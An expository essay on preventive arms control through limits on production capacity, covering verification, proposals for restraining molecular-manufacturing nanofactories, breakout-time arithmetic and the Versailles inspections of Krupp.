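# Controlling weapons production before an arms race: limits on factories and output for technologies still in development

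## What arms control can limit, and at which stage

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to restrain the weapons they would use against each other. The best-known agreements limit the number of weapons that armed forces already own, such as nuclear missiles, or ban a whole class of them, such as chemical weapons. A less familiar proposal concerns weapons that do not exist yet but that factories could produce quickly and in large numbers once the technology matures. States would accept a production limit, which is a ceiling on production capacity or on output. Production capacity is the number of weapons, or the amount of their critical ingredient, that a state's plants could make in a given time. Laboratories could continue their research, and governments would agree on the ceiling while no arms race or crisis was under way.

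Scholars have not settled on one definition of arms control. Daase and Kuhn (2025), in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, a course text from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, include any cooperation between potential adversaries that makes war less likely, reduces the violence if war comes, or lowers the political and economic cost of being prepared for it. These aims can conflict, since a better warning system may prevent an accidental war but cost a great deal of money. Hedley Bull's older definition, quoted in Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, is "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy". Bull wrote that this restraint may apply to the level, character, deployment or use of armaments. He did not name factories, but limiting them is one way to hold down the level of armaments. Non-proliferation limits how many states hold a weapon, and disarmament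 removes the weapon altogether.

### The stages of a weapon's life

A weapon goes through several stages before anyone fires it. Scientists investigate an effect, engineers turn it into a design, and trials show whether the design works. Factories then produce the weapon, depots store it, and military units deploy it. Governments have concluded agreements to limit weapons at each of these stages, though more often at some than at others.

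| Stage | What happens | An agreement that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists find out what is possible | Treaty of Pelindaba (1996): African states undertake not to conduct research on nuclear explosive devices |
| Development | Engineers design a usable weapon | Biological Weapons Convention (1972): parties undertake never to develop biological or toxin weapons |
| Testing | The developer tries the design out | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963): no nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water |
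| Production | Factories make the weapon in quantity | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993): no production, and parties must destroy or convert the plants that made chemical weapons |
| Stockpiling | Armed forces store the weapon | Mine Ban Treaty (1997): parties destroy their stocks of anti-personnel mines |
| Deployment | Units place the weapon ready for use | Outer Space Treaty (1967): no weapons of mass destruction in orbit |
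| Use | Armed forces fire or release it | Geneva Protocol (1925): no chemical or biological weapons in war |

The oldest treaty in the table limits the last stage. Several of the others cover more stages than their row suggests; the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers everything from development to use. The research row is unusual in that the Treaty of Pelindaba explicitly forbids research, but the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance by accounting for nuclear material.

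Preventive arms control means limits that states agree on before anyone has developed or deployed the weapon. It has been rare. Daase and Kuhn observe that states negotiated most agreements only after deployment, because governments are reluctant to give up a technology that may bring them an advantage. They find that only one preventive agreement, the Outer Space Treaty, has remained in force since the United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences. Project Ploughshares points to another, the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before any army had used such lasers in war. In *Technology, Arms Control and World Order* (2020), the physicist Jürgen Altmann also finds preventive elements in the nuclear test treaties and in the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

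The difference is partly a matter of definition. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale long before the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, so it came too late to prevent the weapons themselves, though it could prevent new versions. On either count, no treaty named in these sources puts a ceiling on the factories for a weapon that nobody has yet built, so a proposal to do this has no direct precedent.

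### The security dilemma and two kinds of stability

Suppose states A and B share a border and neither intends to attack. A, uneasy about its defences, opens a plant that can build 100 armed drones a month. B can see the plant but doesn't know what A intends. If B wrongly assumes that A is peaceful, it may lose a war, so it opens a plant that can build 150 a month. To A, this looks like proof that B is preparing something, so A expands its own plant's capacity to 250. Both states have acted in self-defence, but each has spent money it would rather have kept and now faces a more dangerous neighbour.

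Scholars call this spiral the security dilemma. Daase and Kuhn base it on the assumptions that states are the main actors in world politics, that no world police force will protect them from attack, and that no state can be certain what another intends. An agreement can slow the spiral by capping each side's output, for example at 100 drones a month, and by requiring regular visits to both plants so that each government has to guess less about the other. Each state would still be tempted to cheat, because it would gain an advantage by secretly building 200 a month while its neighbour kept to 100.

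Arms-race stability means that neither side gains much by building weapons first or faster. Crisis stability means that neither side gains much by striking or mobilising first. In a 1958 essay that Daase and Kuhn quote, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the lack of crisis stability with an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Both would prefer the encounter to end quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

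Two states can have arms race stability without crisis stability. If A and B stop building drones but keep their existing ones on open airfields, where a surprise attack could destroy them, the arms race is over but a crisis is still dangerous. Factories affect both kinds of stability. If A could switch a civilian plant to drones within a week and B would need a month, B has a reason to bomb that plant early in a crisis and to build a faster plant of its own in peacetime.

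### Forbidding knowledge, the weapon or the capacity to make it

Verification means gathering evidence and judging from it whether a party is keeping an agreement. *Verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the work into steps. Someone first monitors a place or an activity, for instance with a tamper-proof camera in a nuclear plant. Specialists then process and analyse the raw data and try to decide whether what they found is a violation, often with the help of information from other sources. Even very intrusive inspection cannot give complete certainty, as Daase and Kuhn point out, but it can make cheating difficult. How difficult depends a good deal on what the agreement forbids.

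An agreement might forbid knowledge, such as by banning the study of a certain reaction or the writing of a certain kind of program. Inspectors would read scientific journals, visit laboratories, interview staff and search computer files. A determined cheat could escape most of this, because scientists can leave results unpublished, a small team can work in an ordinary building, and the same experiment may have a medical purpose. Altmann, writing about technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) and gene editing, thinks that limits on their military uses alone would require extensive monitoring of data traffic and a right to inspect any site at any time, which he expects armed forces, industry and civil society to find hard to accept. A ban on the underlying knowledge would presumably require even more. AMC Insights (2026), in a comparison of arms control with AI, judges deep access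 to AI systems and their training data to be much harder to implement and justify than reporting duties.

Inspectors can check a limit on the weapons themselves by counting them. New START, a treaty that was due to expire in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia each 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers in total. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can visit a base and compare what they find with the country's declaration, a formal statement of its plants, stocks or output. Both methods may miss hidden stocks. They may also miss weapons that the treaty does not cover, and there can be many of these.

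The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), written for the US Congress, examined the START treaty while Washington and Moscow were still negotiating it. The draft limited deployed missiles, but it probably would not limit the production and storage of spare submarine missiles or of the missile types deployed in fixed land-based launchers. A state could therefore legally build up a reserve and use it later for a breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking an agreement in order to build a militarily important number of weapons. One precaution the office listed for the United States was to keep factories that could build forces beyond the treaty's limits. A ceiling on weapons can thus give each side a reason to keep spare production capacity. The gap is wider for a weapon still in development, because a state with a very large plant and no weapons would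 fully comply with such a ceiling.

If the agreement limits capacity, inspectors look for signs of a plant, such as large buildings, heavy power supply, specialised machines and deliveries of a key ingredient. They then compare the plant's inputs and outputs with its owner's declarations. SIPRI describes how inspectors already do this at nuclear reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and apply standard statistical methods to the plants' records. A capacity limit lengthens the breakout time, which is how long a state needs, once it starts a breakout, to build a militarily important number of weapons.

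Under production limits, prototypes, small laboratory batches and stocks made before the agreement would escape notice. Proponents accept this because they think a handful of weapons rarely decides a war. That is reasonable for drones or missiles, but not for any weapon where a single copy is enough, such as a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

Another difficulty is that many civilian plants are dual use, meaning they can also serve military purposes. An inspector can confirm that such a plant makes vaccines today without learning how quickly it could switch to making weapons. Plants may also be too numerous or too small to find. Daase and Kuhn say the Biological Weapons Convention lacks verification because nobody could check every state and private facility capable of making biological weapons. Altmann expects small facilities to become a problem for other technologies too. Inspecting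 capacity is therefore useful mainly where plants are few, large or distinctive.

Export controls on sensitive materials and machines are one way governments already restrict capacity. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, coordinates such controls for nuclear technology. Altmann considers export controls insufficient because they can delay the spread of a technology to some countries but do nothing about rivalry among the states that produce it. A production limit would have to bind those states as well.

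The choice between controlling a weapon and controlling an industry goes back to the first year after the Second World War. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would take charge of every phase of the development and use of atomic energy, while the United States gave up its national control in stages. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed a convention against producing and using atomic weapons, with measures of control to follow. Neither plan became a treaty. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* treats the dispute as one about sequence, with the Americans wanting controls first and the Soviets disarmament first. The two governments did argue about sequence, but they also disagreed about what to control, since Baruch wanted to control the industry and Gromyko began with the bomb.

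### When nobody knows what the weapon will look like

A technology still in development is hard to ban because nobody knows what form the weapon will take, or often whether there will be one, so the text of a ban has nothing definite to name. Project Ploughshares calls many new technologies "omni-use" because they have military, civilian and private users, and notes that some only improve other weapons. Altmann's book on military nanotechnology covers the engineering of structures a few millionths of a millimetre across and upwards. Its summary at TU Dortmund, his university, lists very small missiles and satellites, implants in soldiers' bodies, metal-free firearms and new chemical and biological agents as possibilities for the following ten to twenty years. A single treaty against "military nanotechnology" would have had to describe all of these.

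Drafters can try to describe a future weapon by its effect. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include any future weapon comparable to the atomic bomb in destructive effect. The blinding-laser protocol took the same approach, and its drafters had the advantage of knowing exactly which injury they wanted to prevent. Under such wording, governments know what they may not do, but inspectors have very little to look for until the weapon exists.

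A production limit avoids some of this because the text can name a machine or an ingredient without describing the weapon. But negotiators have to know which machine or ingredient will hold back mass production, and early on they may not know that either. They also have to accept that the machine may be useful to much of the economy. Altmann sees the same difficulty with 3-D printers, which build an object layer by layer from a digital file, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks limits on their military use would be hard to achieve and would rather control the particular applications that turn out to be dangerous. His approach spares civilian industry, but someone has to recognise a dangerous application before it exists in large numbers.

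Proponents have applied the idea of production limits to two technologies, AI chips and atomically precise manufacturing (APM). AI chips are specialised processors that supply compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI systems. Some proposals would use these chips to check on AI development, and *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* suggested that compute providers could act as intermediaries for regulators, much as financial institutions do. APM, also called molecular manufacturing, is a proposed technology for making products by guiding molecules into exact positions. Nobody has built it yet, but its advocates expect it to lead to nanofactories, machines that could make large objects and possibly the parts for more nanofactories. Concern about how many weapons these machines could make led to the most detailed scheme for limiting production capacity in advance.

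## Proposals for molecular manufacturing

In atomically precise manufacturing (APM), tiny mechanisms would carry molecules to the place where they should bond, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules drift through a liquid or gas and react where they happen to meet. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed the idea in a 1981 paper and popularized it in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He and others have since proposed several ways to keep APM from starting an arms race. These proposals mostly try to control capacity by means such as restricting who may build the machines or what the machines can make, rather than by setting a numerical limit on the output of a state's factories.

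### How a nanofactory would work

Drexler described the mature form of molecular manufacturing in *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, notes by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A nanofactory, desktop-sized or larger, would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and follow a data file as a 3-D printer does. Its smallest devices, tens to hundreds of nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), would join molecules into small blocks. Larger devices would join the blocks into components, and the last stage would assemble a product big enough to hold. Drexler suggests that such machines could make everything that modern industry makes and more. Proponents think one nanofactory could make the parts for another within hours or less.

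The expected speed of molecular manufacturing comes from a scaling law. Drexler and Dennis Pamlin, who works on low-carbon development, point out in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (2013) that mechanical parts can travel at about the same speed whatever their size, so a small part completes its movement sooner. A part travelling a distance L at speed v can make about v/L movements a second. At 10 centimetres a second, a part that travels one centimetre makes 10 movements a second, and one that travels 10 nanometres makes 10 million. Drexler and Pamlin therefore estimate that nanoscale machinery could process material about a million times as fast, for its weight, as conventional machinery does.

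The whole factory would be much slower than this suggests, because its last stage has to join large parts at ordinary speeds. They expect its productivity to resemble that of final assembly in a conventional plant. The advantage is that one machine would do all the work from raw material to finished product.

### An unsettled dispute over feasibility

Living cells are a partial precedent for a nanofactory, since their ribosomes follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins one amino acid at a time. A nanofactory would instead use hard, dry parts arranged like a production line, but nobody can make those parts yet. Drexler proposes starting with softer devices that assemble themselves in solution from biological molecules, then using each generation to build a more capable one.

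The chemist Richard Smalley wrote in *Scientific American* in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical "nanobots" were impossible. In the same magazine, the chemist George Whitesides argued that such systems would resemble living things, and he did not expect any other kind in the foreseeable future. Drexler and his colleagues published detailed replies. Drexler maintains that he never proposed the device Smalley attacked, one that could build anything at all. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, thought a later exchange between Drexler and Smalley had clarified little. He knew of no peer-reviewed paper that criticised the basic concept. Since the concept did not obviously break any law of nature, he thought people should take it seriously as a possibility.

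An official assessment followed in 2006, as part of a review of the US government's nanotechnology programme. *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records Drexler's account of it. By his account, the reviewers found no fundamental problem in his analysis, but said that analysis alone could not settle how reliable or energy-efficient the machines would be. They recommended funding more research, although the executive summary omitted this. Drexler is not a neutral source, but the verdict he reports is more cautious than the claims of some supporters, who were saying by 2003 that the critics had lost the argument.

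In January 2015 Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised programme might possibly build one in that time. As of October 2026 nobody has publicly demonstrated one, so the dispute is still about designs and calculations, as it was in 2006. A government that doubts the technology has little reason to negotiate limits on it. Drexler told Beckstead that large efforts in policy research would be premature until a credible assessment had persuaded more people that APM was feasible.

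### Why its advocates expect new weapons

Drexler and Pamlin expect atomically precise manufacturing to improve ordinary weapons, let armies deploy more of them and shorten the time between a final test and large-scale production. They also expect much smaller devices. One gram would be enough for a mobile machine with several functions, so a tonne of material could yield a million of them. They also worry that cheap non-lethal weapons may lower the threshold for starting an attack.

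In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Chris Phoenix, who had worked on nanofactory design, thought that every piece of equipment could carry a supercomputer at no extra cost. He asked readers to imagine a million drones that navigate and recognise patterns for themselves. Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), considers sophisticated gadgets irrelevant against an enemy who can destroy their owner. He is more concerned that states could enlarge their arsenals very quickly and at low cost, which he expects to make a confrontation between equals unstable.

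Some early warnings were about machines that copy themselves in the open. In 1986 Drexler wrote that these microscopic "replicators" might destroy life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". By 2015 he had told Open Philanthropy that this scenario had nothing to do with factory-style machinery, which would make dangerous products only if someone intended it to. Phoenix still thought that free-living replicators were possible in theory and that terrorists or careless hobbyists might release them. A limit on factories would hardly help against such replicators, since a single copy would be enough to start the spread, as with a contagious pathogen.

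### Developing the technology in the open

Drexler and Pamlin consider cooperative development far less risky than an arms race or dominance by one state. Their main worry is that a government could be surprised because it overlooks a military use of the new technology, misjudges how well it works, knows too little about a rival's capabilities or reacts too slowly to what it learns. They expect many such mistakes during the transition, with potentially enormous consequences if the governments involved are adversaries.

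They compare APM with nuclear weapons in detail. Both have crucial strategic importance, and in both cases fear of a rival's progress could lead a state to attack first. Several of the differences bear on inspection:

| Aspect | Nuclear explosives | APM systems and products |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Large and specialised | Laboratory scale, common |
| Critical resource | Special nuclear materials | Design information |
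| Effect of a leak | Tools and materials stay where they are | Software tools and designs can spread |
| Judging a rival's forces | Estimates are possible and changes are slow | Type and size may be unknown, and changes can be rapid |
| Defining the subject of a treaty | A distinct class of devices with few uses | Very diverse products from general-purpose tools |
| Monitoring an agreement | Inspections at nuclear sites | Openness across many fields of research |

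These differences would make molecular manufacturing much harder to inspect than nuclear work, because inspectors would have no rare ingredient to weigh and no distinctive building to look for, at least while the work remained at laboratory scale. Drexler and Pamlin therefore propose that laboratories in many countries develop the technology together, so that each government could follow the others' progress by taking part in the work. Their checklist for openness includes admitting visiting researchers, sharing equipment with foreign users and entering results in an open database.

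This proposal contains little arms control. In their discussion of security, Drexler and Pamlin set no ceiling on nanofactories or their output, name no monitoring body and provide no penalty for staying out. They hope that cooperation will create enough transparency for governments to conclude and check binding agreements later. Until then, the scheme is a transparency measure, meaning voluntary disclosure or access without a binding limit. Their comparison with nuclear weapons also suggests a drawback. If design information is the critical resource, open research gives it to every participant, including one that later decides to work alone.

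Drexler keeps arms control in the background. He told Open Philanthropy that centring discussion on it would frame APM wrongly and draw attention away from uses in energy, clean water and medicine. He also argued that APM would ease shortages that people expect to cause wars this century, so governments that planned for those wars would take needless risks. His concern about framing has some merit, because a government that first hears of APM as a weapon is more likely to respond with a military programme. But his argument about shortages assumes that abundance would leave states with less to fight over. Gubrud expects APM to give them more to fight over in some places, because it would allow large-scale exploitation of the oceans, Antarctica and space. He thinks disputes over who owns these could divide even friendly democracies.

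### Restricting the machine

Another possibility is to build the limit into the factory. Drexler suggested restricted nanofactories that could make only a narrow range of products, perhaps widened carefully over time. He expects that, for efficiency, each mechanism would have to specialise in particular input molecules, so a general-purpose nanofactory would combine many mechanisms. A restricted one would presumably leave most of them out. Drexler thinks converting it by hand into a general-purpose nanofactory would be very difficult, because the owner would need tools that were just as capable and as worrying.

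Restricting what the machines can make comes closest, of all the proposals, to a production limit. If the restrictions were well designed, a country could own thousands of these machines and still be unable to make weapons with them. The permitted range of products would have to be narrow, because a machine that makes small motors, batteries and processors for civilian customers can make most of the parts of a drone. The restriction also applies only to those who use restricted machines, which is why Drexler calls ensuring that nobody builds unsafe ones mainly an institutional problem.

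Phoenix thought the safest course might be a single international programme to develop the technology and then distribute it widely, with tight technical controls on its use. Some form of international administration would probably be necessary as well. Like Baruch's 1946 proposal, the plan would put an international body in charge of an industry before rival national versions developed.

Phoenix favoured wide distribution partly for security, because people without access to the cheap water filters and computers a nanofactory could make would have a strong incentive to steal or copy the technology. A nanofactory would also be valuable and easy to hide, so he expected black markets to be difficult to prevent. He thought that designing, funding and setting up the necessary bodies might take more than a decade, and that a country with an established programme of its own would be less likely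 to join. He wrote that the joint programme might even serve as arms control, but only if something restrained nations from developing the technology independently and without monitoring.

### Banning particular uses, or the whole field

Altmann starts from the weapons. His 2005 study covers nanotechnology in general and leaves molecular manufacturing to a longer book, but his method would apply to the products of either. The analyst examines the technology and its military uses, judges both against a set of criteria, and then designs limits and ways to verify them. One group of criteria concerns existing treaties and the law of war. Another covers whether an application would make a surprise attack more tempting, feed an arms race or spread to other states. The rest concern harm to people, the environment and society, mainly in peacetime.

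Most of the resulting limits ban kinds of equipment, starting at the development stage. Altmann would prohibit missiles and mobile robots smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres, and small arms and ammunition that contain no metal. He would also ban all space weapons and, if possible, reusable uncrewed armed vehicles and aircraft. Narrow exceptions would allow, for example, fireworks and robots that search damaged buildings.

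He chose size as the main criterion for small devices because an inspector can judge it from the outside. He thinks a rule that a human must decide when a robot fires would be practically impossible to verify in advance, since the owner could easily change the software. Under his scheme, inspectors would visit bases, training grounds, laboratories and factories, carrying portable microscopes to check for robots too small to see.

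Altmann's proposal describes what an inspector would do more clearly than any other proposal for molecular manufacturing, but it does little to limit quantity. A state could obey every ban while its factories acquired the capacity to make millions of the forbidden items. Altmann did want to keep the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which set numerical ceilings on tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and to introduce similar rules in other regions. Like the bans, those ceilings restrict weapons but not the factories that make them.

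Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, sketches two versions of a treaty for "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules. One follows the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and would reserve nanotechnology for peaceful purposes. The other would prohibit nanotechnological exploration and engineering altogether. Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, thought governments would have to choose between regulation and abolition. He expected them to prefer regulation because so much money was already going into the field.

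He raised the main difficulties himself but did not resolve them. Inspectors would have to establish the purpose of research, companies would want to protect their secrets, and somebody would have to separate defensive from offensive work. His example shows how hard this last task would be. The US Army had just given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $50 million to develop protective uniforms, and the institute's director was already talking about the psychological effect on an enemy of seemingly invincible soldiers.

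Altmann called the treaty idea "not very convincing" without giving his reasons. One may be that the analogy with space is weak. Radar and telescopes can track objects in orbit, whereas any chemistry laboratory works with molecules. Howard did not expect early negotiations in any case. New weapons of mass destruction had been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, since 1978, but he considered the forum too deadlocked to begin even preliminary talks.

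### Changing the security system

Gubrud doubts that limits would last if states kept threatening each other with force. The international regimes he considers would combine arms control, verification and transparency with limited national forces and collective security, in which states jointly resist an aggressor. Even these regimes would need unprecedented cooperation and restraint. He concludes that the world will ultimately need an integrated international security system.

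Altmann reaches a similar view because he thinks limits on these technologies would need intrusive inspections. Citizens already accept such checks on workplaces, company accounts and suspected criminals, but armed forces depend on secrecy and could not do their job under them. He therefore hopes for stronger international criminal law and a gradual move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force. The difficulty with both arguments is that a much larger problem would have to be solved before this specific one, and states that had agreed to pool their security in this way would have far less need of a production limit.

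| Proposal | What it would limit | Stage | Verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint open development (Drexler and Pamlin) | No weapon or factory; it reduces secrecy | Research and development | Participants see one another's work | Spreads know-how to states that may later leave |
| Restricted nanofactories (Drexler, to Open Philanthropy) | The range of products a machine can make | Production | No procedure specified | Does not bind the builder of an unrestricted machine |
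| International programme (Phoenix) | Independent programmes and unsafe uses | Development to use | International administration and technical controls | Hidden programmes and black markets |
| Bans on particular military uses (Altmann) | Small robots and missiles, metal-free arms and other equipment | Development onwards | On-site inspection, mostly by eye | Leaves production capacity untouched |
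| Peaceful-use treaty (Howard) | Non-peaceful nanotechnology | Research to use | Left open | Civilian and military research look alike |
| Complete ban (Howard) | All nanotechnological engineering | Research onwards | Left open | Gives up the civilian benefits |
| Integrated security system (Gubrud) | National military capabilities | Mainly production and deployment | Mutual verification and transparency | Needs unprecedented cooperation |

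### A state that develops the technology alone

A technically advanced state could stay outside these arrangements, or join and cheat, and build a general-purpose nanofactory by itself. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that existing policy offered no effective way to restrict independent development. Rules like those for nuclear weapons could probably control access to finished nanofactories, but a state that can build its own would not need that access.

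Other governments might have some warning before a country develops molecular manufacturing. According to Beckstead, Drexler thought that informed observers would notice earlier advances, such as stiffer nanoscale structures and molecular machines with more moving parts. A secret project could still surprise them, though he considered one implausible in the climate of 2014. This is only limited reassurance, because the climate would change once governments believed in the technology. Phoenix expected much less warning at the end, because he thought a working nanofactory could follow well within a year of the first assembler, a microscopic device that can build a copy of itself.

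Joint development would help countries detect a state that was working alone. If the leading laboratories normally publish and exchange staff, other countries will notice when one country's specialists stop doing so. Drexler and Pamlin don't say how those countries should respond. Restricted nanofactories would not slow the lone state, and might leave its neighbours worse off if they owned no other kind. Phoenix's international programme would be in a stronger position if it was ahead of the lone state, since its members would then have the technology too. If it was behind, the lone state would have little reason to accept its controls.

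Under Howard's peaceful-use treaty, a state seeking weapons could do most of the development legally as civilian research and turn to weapons at the end. Howard's alternative, a complete ban, would put that state in breach from the start, but the states that complied would have given up the expertise they needed to recognise the work or respond to it. Altmann's inspectors could find forbidden robots in a country that let them in, but only after it had made some.

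Altmann also suggested that the leading state show restraint. In 2005 he estimated that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He argued that it could hold back in the most dangerous areas for a considerable time without facing a threat from others, and that governments could use the time to negotiate. This depends on the leader having a wide margin and being willing to give some of it up. A state that has chosen to work alone to get ahead is unlikely to be willing.

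Opinions differ on how much a country would gain by developing atomically precise manufacturing first. Gubrud argues that the cost of development rises steeply the earlier a country attempts it, so even an enormous effort would gain a lead of a few years at most. The leader would then have to decide whether to use that time to stop any competitor from emerging. He doubts that politicians would dare to attack a country with a large nuclear arsenal. Phoenix is less confident and thinks many factors would tempt the leader to strike while its advantage lasted.

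In all the proposals, development becomes cheaper with time. Phoenix expected that a programme costing billions of dollars in 2003 would cost perhaps $100 million a decade later, which many companies and countries could afford. No nanofactory has been built, but if costs do fall over time, an agreement would have to cover a growing number of later developers as well as the leader.

A limit on production would give inspectors a second chance, because even a lone state has to manufacture in quantity before it has a large arsenal. Inspectors would learn little from tracking raw materials, since Drexler thinks a nanofactory could take carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen from the air. They might learn more from tracking energy use. Drexler suggests that nanofactories would use perhaps five or ten times the theoretical minimum energy, which is on the same scale as making metals from ore, and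 that a fast machine would need adequate cooling. A plant that produced thousands of tonnes of weapons would therefore use power and give off heat like heavy industry, and satellites might detect it. A single nanofactory in a laboratory would be much harder to detect, so the warning time would depend on how quickly the state could turn one machine into many.

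## Why production capacity matters: the arithmetic of breakout

A production limit protects the states that keep it only if a cheat needs more time to build a dangerous arsenal than the others need to notice and react. As a condition:

**breakout time > detection time + decision time + response time**

Breakout time and detection time both start with the first forbidden step, and detection time ends when another party has evidence it believes. Decision time is how long governments then take to argue about that evidence and choose what to do. Response time is how long the chosen measure takes to have an effect, such as the months a neighbour needs to build enough weapons of its own. If inspectors would find a hidden plant within a year, and the other members would need six months to decide and six more for their response to take effect, the limit has to keep every member more than two years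 from a dangerous arsenal.

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the later steps count because the risk of detection alone may not deter a cheat, who must also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises the article in which Iklé developed this argument. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. If the injured states merely rebuilt the forces they would have had without the treaty, he thought, the deterrent would also be weak. A cheat would gain if undetected and be no worse off than before if caught. He wanted states to show in advance that they would respond to violations by spending more on defence and risking a new arms race.

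Iklé was writing mainly about a ban on nuclear tests. Under a production limit, the injured states also need factories to respond, so a state that has closed all its plants will respond slowly. Keeping spare plants would shorten its response time, but also its own breakout time.

### How long a fixed capacity takes

The condition depends on W, the militarily important number of weapons, and C, the hidden capacity. Hidden capacity is the number of weapons a year that a cheat can make in plants the inspectors have not found or in civilian plants it has secretly converted. If C stays the same, the breakout time is W / C. With W = 10,000 and C = 100 a year, a breakout would take 100 years, so inspectors could miss several plants with that output without much danger. The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

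Nobody can calculate W exactly. In the foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 study of verification, SIPRI notes that even officials within the same government disagree about what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. W also differs from one treaty member to another. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's violations. Members who don't feel threatened are likely to lengthen the decision time.

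C is hard to estimate too, because it depends on what idle plants and experienced workers could do if a government called on them. The Allies faced this difficulty in Germany after the First World War.

### The factory limits in the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany's factories as well as its weapons. Its terms appear, with historical notes, in the US State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*. Under Article 168, Germany could manufacture arms only in factories at locations the Allied governments had approved, and the Allies could restrict the number of factories. All other establishments that made, stored or designed war material had to close within three months. Article 169 required Germany to surrender any special arms-making machinery that its reduced army did not need. Other articles prohibited trade in arms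 and the manufacture of tanks and poison gas.

Krupp, Germany's principal arsenal during the First World War, became the best-documented case. American prosecutors described the firm's conduct when they opened their case against its managers in December 1947 (Harvard Law School Library, *Transcript for NMT 10*). The Allies had licensed Krupp to make guns with a calibre above 17 centimetres at Essen, and no other armaments. They assigned smaller guns to Rheinmetall and ammunition to other firms.

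*From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) reports that the Allies sent about 400 officers to Germany, and that their military control commission carried out 33,381 inspections before it left in early 1927. In one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels. Eight officers stayed in Essen to watch the main arms plants continuously, over German objections. The commission also paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they helped it find. But it started late, after the German army had disposed of many weapons unobserved, so it never had a reliable count to compare with later findings. The Treaty of Versailles also didn't define war material, so the officers had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles counted.

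The inspectors seem to have reduced what Krupp could make in Germany. The firm later reported losing about 10,000 machines, furnaces, cranes and other installations, and more than 800,000 gauges and tools. Its artillery designers complained that inspectors and informers had tied the firm's hands completely. Krupp wrote these accounts in the Nazi years, when it had reasons to exaggerate its sacrifices, and in one document it was asking the armed forces for higher prices. The designers' complaint was also too sweeping, because Krupp's confidential secretary admitted in a 1942 memorandum, quoted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants*, that the firm had made some artillery material beyond the treaty's limits.

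Krupp's more important evasions preserved the means of rebuilding. The firm kept its skilled workers busy making padlocks, milk cans and cash registers, sometimes at a heavy loss. In Sweden it shared gun designs with the arms maker Bofors, which admitted Krupp's staff to its works and German officers to its firing tests. In January 1922 Krupp secretly agreed with the German defence ministry to develop guns of 17 centimetres and below, the sizes its licence did not cover. That year, with the German navy's approval, it also helped set up a Dutch company that designed submarines for foreign navies. Other German firms and the army worked on aircraft, tanks and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Tanner considers these evasions in production and testing more serious than the army's secret training of extra men, though he thinks it is debatable how much the violations of the 1920s contributed to German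 strength in the late 1930s.

Germany announced the restoration of its military sovereignty on 16 March 1935. A secret German navy history, which the prosecutors quoted, says the first new submarine entered service on 29 June. Others followed about every eight days, and by 1 October the navy had twelve, with trained crews. If the shipyards could have sustained this pace, the fleet would have grown by more than 40 a year, but in March 1937 the navy had only 18. This suggests that Germany had prepared most of the first dozen before the announcement, and that the true breakout time was longer than three and a half months but most of it was hidden.

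The Allies often detected violations without responding to them. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and Germany disarmed faster. But when France and Belgium occupied it in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany turned to passive resistance and inspections virtually stopped for almost two years. A general inspection afterwards found that Germany was complying with about 95 per cent of the terms. In late 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German military had produced warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors, because by then they worried more about a German-Soviet alliance than about treaty violations.

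The condition fails if nobody is willing to respond, no matter how long a breakout takes. But the Treaty of Versailles is only a partial guide to a negotiated limit, because the victors imposed it on a single country. Tanner thinks the resentment this caused in Germany outweighed any gain in security.

### When capacity can double

The simple formula W / C breaks down if the cheat can enlarge the hidden plant. Let d be the doubling time in years. After t years the capacity is C × 2^(t/d), and the total output up to time T is C × d × (2^(T/d) − 1) / ln 2. Setting this total equal to W and solving for T gives

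**T = d × log₂(1 + W ln 2 / (C d))**

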